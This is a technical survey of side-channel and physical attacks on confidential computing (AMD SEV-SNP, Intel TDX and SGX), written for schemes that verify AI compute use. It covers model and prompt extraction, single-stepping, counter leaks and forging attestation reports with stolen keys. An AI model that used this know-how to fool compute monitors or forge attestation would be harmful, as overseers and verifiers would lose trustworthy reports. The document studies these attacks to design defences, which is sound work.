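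Neural networks are a harder target than cryptographic keys. A key has a few hundred or a few thousand independent bits, and the program often writes a value that depends directly on one of them. A network can have millions of weights, and the program loads them before it starts work and doesn't keep rewriting them, so the repetitions in the ciphertext come from intermediate results.

One common source of leakage is ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a network writes the result into memory that already holds zeros, the ciphertext changes only if the original number was positive. Networks perform this operation in long loops, so an observer can learn from one run which of many intermediate results were positive.

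*HyperTheft* uses these facts to imitate a network. Yuan and colleagues trained a second network to turn a record of ciphertext repetitions into a new set of weights that does the same job as the victim's. They did not try to recover each original weight, because a few wrong ones among millions can make a network useless. Training took seven and a half hours (30 rounds of 15 minutes) on one consumer graphics card from 2018. The attacker has to know what type of input the victim network takes, such as chest X-rays, but not its design or the categories it recognises.

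The victim models were mostly image classifiers, ranging from LeNet, a small digit recogniser from the 1990s, to ResNet and the Vision Transformer (ViT). Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights and report accuracies of 77 to 97 per cent. Many of the tests had only two categories, where guessing scores 50 per cent, which makes the low end of that range less impressive. The ten-category tests are more informative. In these, the original ResNet was right in 90 to 95 per cent of cases and the simplest imitation in 68 to 73 per cent. When 21 imitations generated from the same recordings voted on each answer, accuracy rose to between 91 and 94 per cent.

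The attack covered only some of ViT's layers because Yuan and colleagues considered the whole network too large to run inside a TEE. They also had to simulate part of the data collection because the finer of their two recording tools did not work with current SEV-SNP firmware. The results show that information about weights leaks through the ciphertext, but they are weak evidence that anyone could copy a modern language model this way. Such a model has thousands of times as many weights and does most of its arithmetic on accelerators, whose memory would have to be assessed separately.

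A companion attack, *CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), recovers users' inputs to a neural network. The attacker first feeds their own data to the target network and records the resulting ciphertext patterns. They use these patterns to learn how to reconstruct an image or video from the pattern left by someone else's input. The researchers checked whether each recovered input matched its true original more closely than the other 99 candidates from the same category, a test that guessing would pass 1 per cent of the time.

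| Users' inputs | What the attacker already had | Matched, compiled network | Matched, network in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Other images of the same digits | 98.3% | 69.3% |
| Face photographs | Photographs of other people | 87.3% | 70.1% |
| Chest X-rays | X-rays of healthy patients | 66.5% | 55.4% |
| Photographs in 100 categories | Other photographs in those categories | 92.7% | 81.9% |
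| Videos of human actions | Videos of other people doing the same | 51.5% | 37.2% |

A neural network that Glow has compiled into a stand-alone program leaks more than the same network run in PyTorch, because the optimised program reuses memory more tightly and repeats itself more often.

These figures also come from simulated recordings. With the coarser tool, which the researchers could run on real SEV-SNP machines, the attack on ViT matched about 38 per cent of digits and about half of the faces. Both rates are well above chance, but many inputs stay private. Replacing the target with a different network protected against the attack, but retraining it on further data did not, even though that changed about 80 per cent of its weights.

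For compute-use reporting, *CIPHERSTEAL* matters more than *HyperTheft*, because it could expose the confidential tests that a verifier runs on the prover's model. The attack's most demanding condition is unlimited practice on the same network, which the network's owner can meet. But Yuan and colleagues tested the attack only on images and video. They expect text to be technically easier than video, but that is not settled for a large language model that runs mainly on accelerators.

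All of these attacks require a program to write to the same address more than once. A later attack, Relocate-Vote, relaxes that requirement. The hypervisor can ask the hardware to move a CVM's page to another physical address and re-encrypt it under the new address's mask. This lets an attacker compare values that the program never wrote to the same address. The attack reveals the most about data in which one value, usually zero, is far more common than the rest. The address mask is therefore a weaker protection than it seems as long as the hypervisor chooses the addresses.

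### Hiding the ciphertext

AMD's Zen 5 processors offer an optional defense called Ciphertext Hiding. Asad and colleagues explain that the memory controller stops giving a CVM's ciphertext to anyone but the CVM itself, so a hostile hypervisor has no ciphertext to compare. A CVM can refuse to start without the feature, and the attestation report shows whether it is active, so a verifier can require it before accepting reports.

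Ciphertext Hiding closes the channel for attackers who have only software access, such as a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor. Such attackers are most of the threat to a cloud customer, but a prover also has physical access to the machine. The feature restricts who can read ciphertext through the memory controller, but the same ciphertext, with all its repetitions, still travels to the memory modules. A device on the memory bus can record it there, as later attacks such as TEE.fail did. Older AMD processors lack the feature, and any regime that covers existing data centres would have to deal with them for years.

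Like Zen 5, products that already keep the hypervisor from reading ciphertext are still exposed to physical attacks if their encryption is deterministic. Yuan and colleagues note that researchers demonstrated the software attacks on AMD's SEV, but that someone who can listen to the memory bus can attack any TEE with deterministic encryption.

### Making the plaintext change instead

Software can partly compensate for deterministic encryption without new hardware. If a program never writes the same 16 bytes to the same address twice, the ciphertext at that address never repeats. This works against a device on the memory bus as well as against the hypervisor, since the ciphertext no longer reveals repeated values.

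*ZEBRAFIX* (Pätschke, Wichelmann and Eisenbarth, 2025) compares three ways to make the ciphertext change even when a program writes the same value again. The program can store the value at a new address each time, which works for a few well-defined data structures but is impractical for programs in general. It can also combine the value with a random mask or store a counter next to it.

Cipherfix changes a program so that it masks secret values in memory. Each time the program writes a secret value P, it generates a new random number M, stores P XOR M, and keeps M in a separate area. To read the value, it XORs the stored result with M. The slot that received 0, 1, 0 now receives M1, 1 XOR M2 and M3, which have no visible relation. Cipherfix first runs the program several times to find the instructions that handle secrets, and changes only those. It works on compiled programs and doesn't need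 their source code.

Small masks can repeat by chance. An 8-bit mask has only 256 possible values, and Wichelmann and colleagues calculate that a repetition becomes likely after as few as 16 writes. In one encryption routine that wrote single bytes hundreds of thousands of times, they found several thousand repetitions with the two simpler versions of Cipherfix. They found none with the third version, which widens small writes before masking them.

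Wichelmann and colleagues found that protected code took between 2.4 and 17.5 times as long to run as the original, averaged over the cryptographic routines they tested. Most of the variation came from how the program generated its random numbers, and the processor's built-in generator was by far the slowest. With the combination they recommend, wide masks and a fast generator, the code took 5.3 times as long.

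CipherGuard inserts the protection during compilation, so the compiler can reserve space for masks where the program needs them and keep some secrets in registers so that they never reach memory. Using it requires recompiling the program and its libraries from source. Jiang and colleagues measured average slowdowns of 1.76 to 3.10 times for its three variants. They put the slowdown for *Obelix*, which also disguises the order in which a program uses its memory, at hundreds of times.

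Zebrafix divides each 16-byte block in half, with 8 bytes for data and 8 bytes for a counter that increases by one at each write. The example slot receives the counter-data pairs (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 0), which are all different. The counter repeats only after 2^64 writes, which would take over 580 years at a billion writes a second to the same block. Unlike masking, Zebrafix doesn't need a random number for every write, and Pätschke and colleagues found that it performs much better. However, it halves the data that fits in a protected block and changes how the program lays out its memory, which current compilers and programming languages such as C handle badly. Pätschke and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept.

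### What a reporting program can afford

These overheads hardly matter for a small monitoring program. On the server that Wichelmann and colleagues used, OpenSSL needed about half a millisecond for an ECDSA signature without Cipherfix and about two milliseconds with the recommended version of it. The slowest signature protected by that version, an RSA signature in MbedTLS, took 5.7 milliseconds. Even at that speed, signing one report a second would take less than one per cent of one processor core's time, and signing one an hour would take a negligible amount.

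The monitoring program may also have to hash large amounts of data to show which model or dataset a job used. It can do this at full speed, without side-channel protections, because the prover owns the data and already knows it. Only the program's keys and anything the verifier has supplied in confidence need protection. A verifier can insist on the protected version of the software, because the measurement shows which version was loaded.

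Protecting the monitoring program does not protect the attestation key, though, because the program never holds it. On Intel machines, Intel's Quoting Enclave holds the key, so Intel would have to harden that enclave. On AMD machines, the Secure Processor signs reports outside the CVM. The monitoring program does hold the private key for its connection to the verifier. The verifier usually relies on an attestation report to authenticate that key, so a prover who stole it could impersonate the program without forging a report. Hardening the program is therefore still worthwhile, even if it protects only part of the chain.

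If CipherGuard protected a whole AI workload, its average slowdowns would stretch a 100-day training run to between 176 and 310 days. A slowdown of 5.3 times would stretch it to almost a year and a half. No AI company would accept that for the sake of a report. The real slowdown could well be worse, because the measurements come from cryptographic code, where only some of the values in memory depend on the secret. In a neural network, almost every value depends on the weights or the input, so the tool would have to protect nearly everything. Yuan and colleagues doubt in *CIPHERSTEAL* that repairs like Cipherfix's would work for neural networks at all, because those repairs target patterns in cryptographic code that networks do not contain.

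They suggest measures designed for neural networks that would add less overhead. Software could fill unused memory with random values instead of zeros, which would remove the repetitions that ReLU causes, or merge neighbouring steps so that fewer intermediate results reach memory. It could also add a little random noise to those results, since neural networks tolerate small errors. Nobody has measured how well these ideas work against the attack. Noise would make it harder for a verifier to repeat a piece of declared work and compare the results, unless the prover recorded the random numbers.

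In compute-use reporting, only the verifier's tests and cloud clients' models and data would need such protection. A test session might last hours, compared with months for a training run, so a verifier could perhaps accept a defence that slowed its tests threefold, if someone first built one that worked for large networks.

Cipherfix, CipherGuard and Zebrafix change the ciphertext an observer sees at an address, but they don't hide which addresses the program uses. This is harmless for constant-time cryptography, because the addresses don't depend on the key. But some recent large networks take different paths for different inputs, and masking their data would not hide which path they took.

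## Access patterns, timing and hardware counters

Even if memory encryption leaked nothing, the host could still learn about a CVM's activity, because the hypervisor decides which physical memory the CVM gets, when it runs and when to interrupt it. This control reveals which parts of memory the CVM uses, in what order and for how long. On some processors, the hypervisor can also read activity counters and power meters. In compute-use reporting, the prover controls the host and could use these signals to steal the monitoring program's keys or read the verifier's confidential tests. The verifier also wants the counter and power readings, because they indicate how much work a chip has done.

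### Following a program from page to page

Processors divide memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. On AMD's machines, the hypervisor keeps a table of the locations of a CVM's pages and can mark a page as unavailable. When the CVM next uses that page, the processor halts the CVM and notifies the hypervisor, which makes the page available again and resumes the CVM. This interruption is called a page fault. Clouds ordinarily use page faults to allocate memory only when a program needs it, but a hostile host can use them to list the pages a program touches, in order.

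Suppose a program runs code on page A whenever a bit of its key is 0 and on page B whenever the bit is 1. A host that sees the sequence A, B, B, A can infer that the four bits are 0110 without decrypting anything.

As Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues explain in *CounterSEVeillance*, AMD leaves page tracking out of scope and considers a customer's data confidential, but usually not the code. Code can be worth protecting, though, for instance when a cloud client runs its own training software on the prover's machines. The attack in *Lost in the Pages* (2025) uses patterns of memory addresses to recover code running on SEV-SNP in WebAssembly, a portable program format.

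Intel's TDX transfers control of the page tables from the hypervisor to the TDX module, a trusted program that Intel signs. However, the host can still ask the module to temporarily block part of a CVM's memory, which cloud operators need to do when they move a CVM to another server. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues used these requests to regain the host's ability to track which pages a CVM accesses. They also tracked accesses to 64-byte lines within the 4,096-byte pages by testing which lines were in the processor's cache, its store of recently used data. A CVM cannot refuse the blocking requests, and Intel's threat model excludes this type of side channel.

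### Stopping after every instruction

A page can hold about a thousand instructions, so page tracking is often too coarse to expose a key. Single-stepping gives the host much finer detail by setting a timer to interrupt the CVM just after it resumes, so that only one instruction runs. If the timer is too short, nothing runs, and if it is too long, several instructions do.

In *SEV-Step*, Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues (2023) used a timer to step reliably through a program on SEV-SNP one instruction at a time. They forced the processor to look up its memory addresses afresh at each step, which prolonged the first instruction and made it easier for the timer to hit. In a test on 4,000 instructions, they caught every one separately. Without the forced lookups, the timer sometimes overshot, by 37 instructions on average.

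Each step took about 1.6 milliseconds. At that rate, stepping through the billion instructions a processor core can run in one second would take more than 18 days. An attacker therefore uses page tracking to find the sensitive part of a program and single-steps only there. Wilke and colleagues used this method to recover a disk encryption key from a single run by watching which parts of a table the encryption code looked up. They first had to make the CVM use a leaky implementation of the standard cipher AES, which they could do because the disk software did not authenticate its own settings. AMD had not proposed a countermeasure to single-stepping when *Obelix* appeared.

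Intel built a defence against single-stepping into TDX. If interruptions come suspiciously fast, the TDX module lets a random number of instructions run before it returns control to the host. Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, in *TDXdown*, got round this check by slowing the processor's clock, so that only one instruction ran between interruptions that seemed normally spaced. They also developed StumbleStepping, which counts a confidential virtual machine's instructions without controlling where the machine stops. According to *Examining Control Flow Leakage Attacks on TEEs*, the abstract of a talk on this work, they used both techniques against ECDSA signature code in the wolfSSL and OpenSSL libraries.

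In its 2024 security announcement *TDXDown*, Intel accepted that the single-stepping technique defeated the purpose of the protective feature. SecurityWeek reported that Intel rated the flaw low-severity and considered StumbleStepping out of scope. Intel then replaced the timing check with one that counts instructions, which stopped all single-stepping attacks known at the time.

In *TDXploit*, Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues revived single-stepping with a reliability above 99.99 per cent. Hornetz and colleagues explain that an attacker can use other CVMs on the same core to learn the state of the random number generator, and that Intel plans to fix this. Single-stepping takes about 3.7 milliseconds per instruction, so a calculation of three million instructions, which normally takes about a millisecond, would take three hours. A verifier that expects an answer within seconds would notice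 the delay, but the prover may be able to trigger the same calculation when no verifier is waiting.

### Reading the processor's counters

Processors have performance counters that record events such as instructions executed, branches taken and divisions performed. Intel's SGX turns most of them off while a protected program runs, but AMD left them running for CVMs. Gast and colleagues found that while a CVM ran, the host could observe 228 of the 335 types of event they examined. By single-stepping the CVM, they obtained a separate counter reading for each instruction.

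One target was a program that checks six-digit one-time passwords by comparing the digits in order and stopping at the first mismatch. If the password is 482913 and the attacker tries 471000, the program stops at the second digit. The branch counter reveals this, so the attacker learns that the 4 is right and the 7 is wrong. The attacker can therefore find the password one digit at a time, with at most ten tries for each, whereas blind guessing could take a million. In the experiments, the attack needed 31.1 guesses on average.

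The same method recovered 4,096-bit RSA keys from the Mbed TLS library. It succeeded on all ten test keys, each from a single signature and in less than eight minutes. The counters can also expose very small timing differences. In one encryption scheme, a division took seven or eight clock cycles depending on the size of the result. Earlier researchers could not detect this difference on the same generation of processor, but Gast and colleagues used the counters to tell the two apart in 398 of 400 runs.

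AMD had argued that constant-time code already protects cryptographic libraries. Gast and colleagues reply that a CVM also contains an operating system and many ordinary programs that were not written for this setting, and that auditing them all could take decades of work. A monitoring program for compute-use reporting should therefore be small, and its CVM should contain as little other software as possible.

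An attacker can use power readings instead of hardware counters, because different instructions use different amounts of energy. PwrLeak, a 2023 attack, identified the type of each instruction by combining single-stepping with the power figures that AMD processors make available to software. Gast and colleagues describe it as an attack on SEV-SNP that sometimes also revealed information about the data, but Wilke and colleagues say that it was tested only on the original version of SEV and that it is unclear whether it works on later ones. AMD's general position is that SEV-SNP cannot prevent every side channel and that the owner of the virtual machine must deal with the rest.

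### What the host can learn about AI work

The best measurements concern the text that people send to a language model. Software first splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's number in a table. Different tokens are in different places in the table, so the sequence of lookups reveals the text. Hornetz and colleagues tested this on Intel TDX with two small open models, using 500 questions and 500 invented user profiles.

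| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between recovered and original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Profiles in which all credit card details leaked | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Average time to tokenise a question under observation | 62 ms | 346 ms |

The attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights. The attack works even if the model runs on an accelerator, because tokenisation normally happens on the main processor. The attacker must first locate the table by sending thousands of prompts, which took about six hours for Llama. The result remains valid until the program restarts.

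If the program were running a verifier's confidential tests, the prover could read the questions. The verifier could make this harder by restarting the program for each session and allowing only its own prompts, so the prover would have no chance to prepare. Hornetz and colleagues told Intel and several AI companies about the attack in November 2025.

Access patterns can also reveal the model. DeepCache, an earlier study cited by Hornetz and colleagues, worked out a neural network's architecture from its cache use. Page tracking should give similar information about a network that runs on the main processor. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, at two bytes per weight, fills 8,192 pages. If a program reads a block of that size and then repeats the pattern 31 times, the network probably has 32 layers of that size.

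Memory access patterns can also reveal other properties of a language model's workload. The model normally reads through its weights once for each token it generates, so the number of passes gives the length of the answer. Larger batches of requests need more memory for intermediate results. Training runs forward through the layers, then backward, and then overwrites the weights, whereas ordinary inference only runs forward. In a mixture-of-experts network, each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks of weights, and the memory pages in use show which ones.

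These inferences are weaker for large models, because an accelerator keeps the weights in its own memory, outside the hypervisor's page tables. This leaves mainly tokenisation, scheduling and data transfers visible to the host. Gloria Z says training and inference also have distinct patterns of power use and network traffic, but gives no measurements and is unsure how much detail those signals contain.

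### Making every access look the same

Oblivious execution is meant to make what the host observes independent of what the program is doing. Its main tool is oblivious RAM (ORAM), which stores data so that the host can't tell which item a program is accessing. In the simplest version, the program reads every item and discards all but the one it needs. This is secure but slow, because fetching one item from a million requires reading all of them.

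Path ORAM is faster because it stores the data in a tree, and the program reads only the nodes on one path from the root to a leaf. In a tree with 1,024 leaves, each path has 11 nodes. The program then assigns the requested item to a new random path and writes the nodes back. Two requests for the same item therefore usually use different paths, so the host cannot tell that the item was the same.

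*Obelix* applies this to a program's code as well as its data. An earlier tool, Obfuscuro, divided programs into blocks of equal size, but the blocks contained different numbers of instructions, so a host that single-stepped through them could tell them apart. *Obelix* builds blocks that look alike even to such a host and fetches each one through an ORAM. It also changes the ciphertext at every write, which protects against the attacks on deterministic encryption.

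If *Obelix* slowed programs by a factor of 300, in line with Jiang and colleagues' figure, a signature that normally takes half a millisecond would take 150 milliseconds. That would easily be fast enough for a monitoring program, but a 100-day training run would take 82 years.

Protecting only one vulnerable step adds far less overhead. Hornetz and colleagues put the token table in an oblivious data structure, which made lookups 52 to 369 times slower. Each lookup still took only microseconds, much less than the model needs to process the token, so a verifier could reasonably require this protection for its own tests.

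A CVM could also try to detect an attack. Gast and colleagues suggest using SecureTSC, an AMD feature that gives the CVM a clock the hypervisor cannot alter. Single-stepping and heavy page tracking interrupt a program far more often than normal, which would cause unexplained jumps in the times the program reads from the clock. The program could then sign nothing until the interruptions stopped.

### Hiding the counters also hides the work

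The obvious defence against CounterSEVeillance is to hide the counters from the host. Intel TDX already does this by switching to a different set of counter values whenever a CVM starts or stops running. AMD told Gast and colleagues that it would introduce a similar feature, and SecurityWeek reported that it would come with the Zen 5 processors. Intel's version can still leak information because a physical core can run two programs at once. In *Telescope*, the attacker read the counters from the other hardware thread on the CVM's core and recovered a 2,048-bit RSA key almost exactly.

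Cloud companies use the counters to bill customers, balance loads and detect forbidden activity such as cryptocurrency mining, and Gast and colleagues warn that hiding them would make malicious work easier to conceal. A verifier looking for undeclared AI work has almost the same problem. Gloria Z suggests comparing a prover's declarations with the counters, but acknowledges that the counters can also leak secrets.

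The reliability of compute-use reports also depends on who reads the counters. If the host reads them, the prover can alter the figures before passing them on. If the monitored CVM reads them, the readings cover only its own work and exclude any second CVM that the prover runs beside it. A trustworthy meter would have to cover the whole chip and operate below the hypervisor, where the prover cannot change it. It could then send its readings only to the verifier, keeping them hidden from the host. But a prover with a valuable model would not want the verifier to see detailed readings either.

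### How coarse a reading can be

One compromise is to make the counters slightly inaccurate. *TEEcorrelate* (2025) proposes a defence that keeps each visible counter within 1,024 of its true value, with an estimated slowdown of less than 0.09 per cent. Attacks that had taken between 0.58 and 429 seconds would take between one and 775.6 days. That may be enough protection for a cloud customer, but a prover has the machine for years and could run an attack for a day, so the monitoring program would also have to replace its keys often.

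A core that runs three billion instructions a second completes about 10^13 in an hour, so an error of 1,024 instructions changes the total by only about one part in ten billion. Over one millisecond, the core runs three million instructions, and the difference between two readings is wrong by at most 0.07 per cent. The defence hides what a single instruction did, but readings every millisecond would still show how a program's activity varies over time. The meter must release its readings less often to hide this pattern in a training run.

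Suppose an accelerator averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second while training an 80-layer network. Each training step takes 2.4 seconds, with 0.8 seconds for the forward pass and 1.6 seconds for the backward pass. If we ignore pauses for communication, the accelerator spends 10 milliseconds on each layer in the forward pass.

| Time between readings | Readings per hour | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
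| One hour | 1 | Total operations in about 1,500 training steps |
| One minute | 60 | When jobs start and stop |
| One second | 3,600 | The approximate length of a training step |
| One millisecond | 3,600,000 | Forward and backward phases, and probably the individual layers |

The hourly total is 1.44 × 10^18 operations. The 3.6 million millisecond readings add up to the same number, so they do not improve the count, but they do reveal more about the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. The hourly total would fit a model with 70 billion weights trained on 3.4 million tokens, or one with 7 billion weights trained on 34 million, and the verifier could not tell which from the total alone. With ten millisecond readings for every layer, the verifier could probably count the layers and estimate how the work divides among them.

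Coarse readings also limit how much information can leak. A reading accurate to 0.1 per cent distinguishes about 1,000 levels, or ten bits of information. Over the 116 days of undeclared work in Gloria Z's example, hourly readings from one chip would total about 3.5 kilobytes, and millisecond readings of the same accuracy about 12.5 gigabytes. These are upper limits, and real readings would contain much less, but even at the limit the hourly readings could hold only a tiny fraction of a large model.

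The meter itself would have to enforce the reporting interval. If the verifier could request a running total at any moment, it could subtract two totals requested a millisecond apart to get a reading for that millisecond. Fixed reporting times prevent this, but the reports would still reveal commercially sensitive information, such as how busy an inference service is at different hours. A prover might ask to report daily totals instead, which would work just as well for checking a limit on total computation.

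An hourly total is enough for compute accounting, the simplest of the three levels of reporting that O'Gara and colleagues describe. The total cannot distinguish an hour of training from an hour of busy inference, because both can use the same number of operations. Workload classification needs more frequent readings, perhaps one every second, but these begin to reveal how the prover trains. The chip could analyse the frequent readings and release only the total and a label such as "training". This would keep the prover's methods private, but the verifier would have to trust the software that assigned the label and the key that signed it.

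## How leaked keys lead to forged attestation reports

A digital signature depends on the message and the private key, not on the device that computes it, so anyone who learns a chip's attestation key can use an ordinary laptop to sign any measurement. The signature will be as valid as the chip's own. The key is only 256 bits long on Intel's servers and 384 on AMD's. Between September 2025 and May 2026, researchers published four attacks that extract secrets of this kind from commercial servers. Three use cheap devices attached to the memory, and one uses only software.

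### What a forger can write

A forged report passes every check that makes up remote attestation.

| Verifier's check | How a forger with the key satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The report contains the new nonce | The forger receives the nonce and copies it into the report |
| The measurement matches the approved software | The approved measurement is usually public, so the forger copies that too |
| The firmware is up to date | The forger enters the version for which the key is valid |
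| The signature leads back to the vendor's root certificate | The vendor certified the key before it leaked |

The approved software doesn't have to run at all, and the server can spend the time on an undeclared job.

The chip's identity is harder to fake. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, a proposal for certifying which organisation manages a machine, notes that the vendor's certificate ties each key to one chip. Forged reports therefore carry the identity of the chip whose key leaked. This helps a cloud customer, because a key stolen from a server in someone's garage can't produce reports that appear to come from a large provider's data centre. It restrains a prover much less, because the prover owns the declared chips and wants their identifiers on the reports. The prover would need a leaked key for each server whose work it wanted to misreport. In Gloria Z's example, the undeclared work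 amounts to 100 accelerators, or about 13 servers if each holds eight.

### Why one signature is enough

Both vendors sign with ECDSA, which has a property that makes small leaks very damaging. For every signature, the signer picks a new secret number k. If z is the hash of the message, d is the private key and r is a public number derived from k, the signer calculates

s = (z + r × d) / k (mod n)

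Here "mod n" means that only the remainder after division by a fixed public number n counts. The signature consists of r and s, and anyone can work out z from the message, so only k and d are unknown. Someone who learns k can rearrange the formula and calculate the private key:

d = (s × k − z) / r (mod n)

In practice n has 256 or 384 bits, but the arithmetic also works with n = 23. Take d = 7, k = 5, r = 4 and z = 3. Then z + r × d is 31, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. Dividing 8 by 5 gives s = 20, because 5 × 20 = 100 also leaves 8. An observer who has learned k calculates 20 × 5 − 3 = 97, which leaves 5, and divides that by 4. The result is the private key, d = 7, because 4 × 7 = 28 also leaves 5.

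An attacker can therefore try to recover the nonce k instead of the private key d. k is easier to recover because the signing program processes it in many small steps, and deterministic encryption exposes those steps to anyone who can record the memory traffic. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation to obtain an Intel key.

### Two attacks on DDR4 servers

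WireTap and Battering RAM, both from autumn 2025, work on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5. Both require an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which uses a passive interposer to record memory traffic without altering it. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, the target was an Intel server running the newer, large-memory version of SGX, and a logic analyser (an instrument that records digital signals) captured the encrypted data. Intel explains that the researchers built a dictionary matching ciphertexts to plaintexts for data with few possible values. *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025) reports that they used the recorded traffic to extract cryptographic keys from SGX.

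The researchers then used what they had extracted against four blockchain networks that rely on SGX. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they used a forged attestation to join the test version of one, Secret Network, which sent them the secret seed that its members share. They advised such networks to require some further permission before accepting a party as a trusted member.

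Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an active interposer. The device passes memory addresses through unchanged while the server starts up. Later it redirects some of them, so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory and the processor grants access to data it should protect. Intel acknowledges that on its machines this lets the attacker read and write SGX-protected memory at will, including attestation keys. According to the abstract of a conference talk on the attack, reposted by cysecstream (2026), the interposer costs 50 dollars, and the researchers extracted SGX's provisioning key and bypassed attestation on fully updated SEV-SNP machines. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack affects all systems with DDR4 memory that run confidential workloads in public clouds.

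The researchers had in mind a cloud whose staff or government might interfere with it. KU Leuven gives data centre maintenance workers and large-scale state surveillance as examples of who might have the necessary access, and says that the attack leaves no trace. This is a problem for the proposal to make chips tamper-evident, because the interposer goes into the memory slot, outside the chip, and is removed afterwards. An inspector who examined only the processor would find nothing. A seal would also have to cover the memory modules and slots.

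### TEE.fail and current servers

Chuang and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the WireTap team, disclosed a DDR5 attack in October 2025 that cost under $1,000, despite hopes that DDR5 would be too fast for cheap equipment. They built the interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and ordinary soldering irons, and recorded the traffic with outdated logic analysers not designed for the purpose. A 2020 attack on an earlier type of memory had needed a set-up that cost around $170,000.

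Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. This would seriously hinder a technician with a few minutes in a server room, but not the owner, who installed the operating system. The same page says the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says about 15. Neither figure is likely to include the time needed to build the equipment and learn to use it, but each additional server could take little time. At 15 minutes each, the 13 servers in the example above would take a little over three hours.

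On Intel machines, the attack obtained the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which is more useful to an attacker than the attestation key. The PCK certifies attestation keys, so anyone who holds it can create new ones and certify them without Intel's Quoting Enclave. Intel uses the same certification enclave for SGX and TDX, so Chuang and colleagues could sign reports for both. They took the key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's checks can return. They then produced a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it verified at the same status.

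AMD's attestation key did not leak in this attack. The AMD Secure Processor signs reports inside the processor chip, whereas Intel's enclaves sign them in ordinary protected memory. Sakurai makes the same distinction when describing whose keys a memory attack can reach. However, Chuang and colleagues did extract signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 server. Ciphertext Hiding was available on that server, but it restricts the hypervisor and not a device on the memory bus.

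A stolen application key can be as harmful as a stolen attestation key. The researchers attacked Secret Network again, this time without stealing Intel's keys. They extracted one member's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key that all members share. Perfect protection of the vendor's attestation keys would not have prevented this. In a compute-use reporting scheme, a prover who stole the monitoring program's connection key could similarly impersonate the program.

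The blockchain networks are the nearest thing to a working test of compute-use reporting, because strangers own the machines, can make money by cheating and must appear honest to stay in. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system, uses TDX to keep the operators who assemble blocks of transactions from exploiting what they see. Chuang and colleagues showed, on an instance that was not live, that an operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. The researchers could also pass off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, which matters a great deal when the declared work runs on accelerators.

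Intel's notice on the TEE.fail attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable server processors and the later Xeon 6 among the platforms it covers. The earlier WireTap and Battering RAM attacks used third-generation Xeon Scalable processors. Together, the three attacks reach every generation of Intel server processor from the third to Xeon 6.

### A root seed extracted by software

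Shen and Qin attacked AMD's attestation at its source on Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker must control the server's software and be able to reinstall old firmware, which owners can normally do through the small management computer built into the server. The attacker doesn't need to attach a device to the memory or open the case.

In 2021, AMD disclosed a flaw in how Milan's Secure Processor decrypts its firmware but gave no technical details. Shen and Qin worked out the flaw and used it to run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD can't repair the faulty code on chips already sold because it is permanent. AMD had instead raised the firmware version number. Because the keys are versioned, an attacker running the flawed firmware could get only that version's key.

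The second part removes this protection. The chip derives the keys for all firmware versions from a root seed stored in fuses. AMD blocked the Secure Processor's later software from reading these fuses but not from writing to them, which let Shen and Qin recover the whole 256-bit seed in two independent ways. An attacker with the seed can calculate the key for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released, so a verifier gains nothing by insisting on the newest firmware.

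The leak may also expose the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which AMD offers to cloud providers as an alternative to the chip's own versioned key. Shen and Qin explain that a VLEK reaches the chip through a channel protected by that versioned key. If a forger obtained a VLEK this way, the forged reports would carry no chip identifier, so the verifier could not tell which machine had leaked its secrets.

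An earlier group had extracted the same secrets from AMD Zen 1 to Zen 3 processors in 2021 by disturbing the chip's power supply at precisely timed moments, which required opening the server. The new attack matters because it would leave a seal on the case intact, and because it falls within the threat that AMD says SEV-SNP is built to withstand, an attacker who controls the host's software.

AMD published a security brief on the first part of the attack in May 2026, but told Shen and Qin that an internal expert saw no need to act on the second. AMD's reason was that the second part depends on the first, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. The researchers confirmed this dependence, but it offers little reassurance on Milan. Anyone who reinstalls the old firmware there will always be able to exploit the disclosed flaw, and the second part of the attack defeats the versioned key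 that was the defence against this.

Shen and Qin found that the later Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors block this route into the Secure Processor by comparing the decrypted firmware with a stored hash. Their experiments on the fuses all used Milan, so it is unknown whether an attacker who got into a newer chip's Secure Processor another way could obtain the seed. They recommend that AMD protect the fuses against writing. They also suggest deriving keys from the firmware's actual contents, though this would prevent an updated machine from signing under an older version, which SEV-SNP was designed to allow.

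| Attack | Access and equipment | Secret obtained | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Device on the memory, up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX attestation key | DDR5 servers, AMD |
| Battering RAM | Device on the memory, about $50 | Intel SGX provisioning key | DDR5 servers |
| TEE.fail | Device on the memory, under $1,000, and control of the kernel | Intel PCK for SGX and TDX, and application keys on AMD | DDR4 servers, AMD's attestation key |
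| Milan seed extraction | Control of the server's software and firmware | AMD root seed | AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5, Intel |

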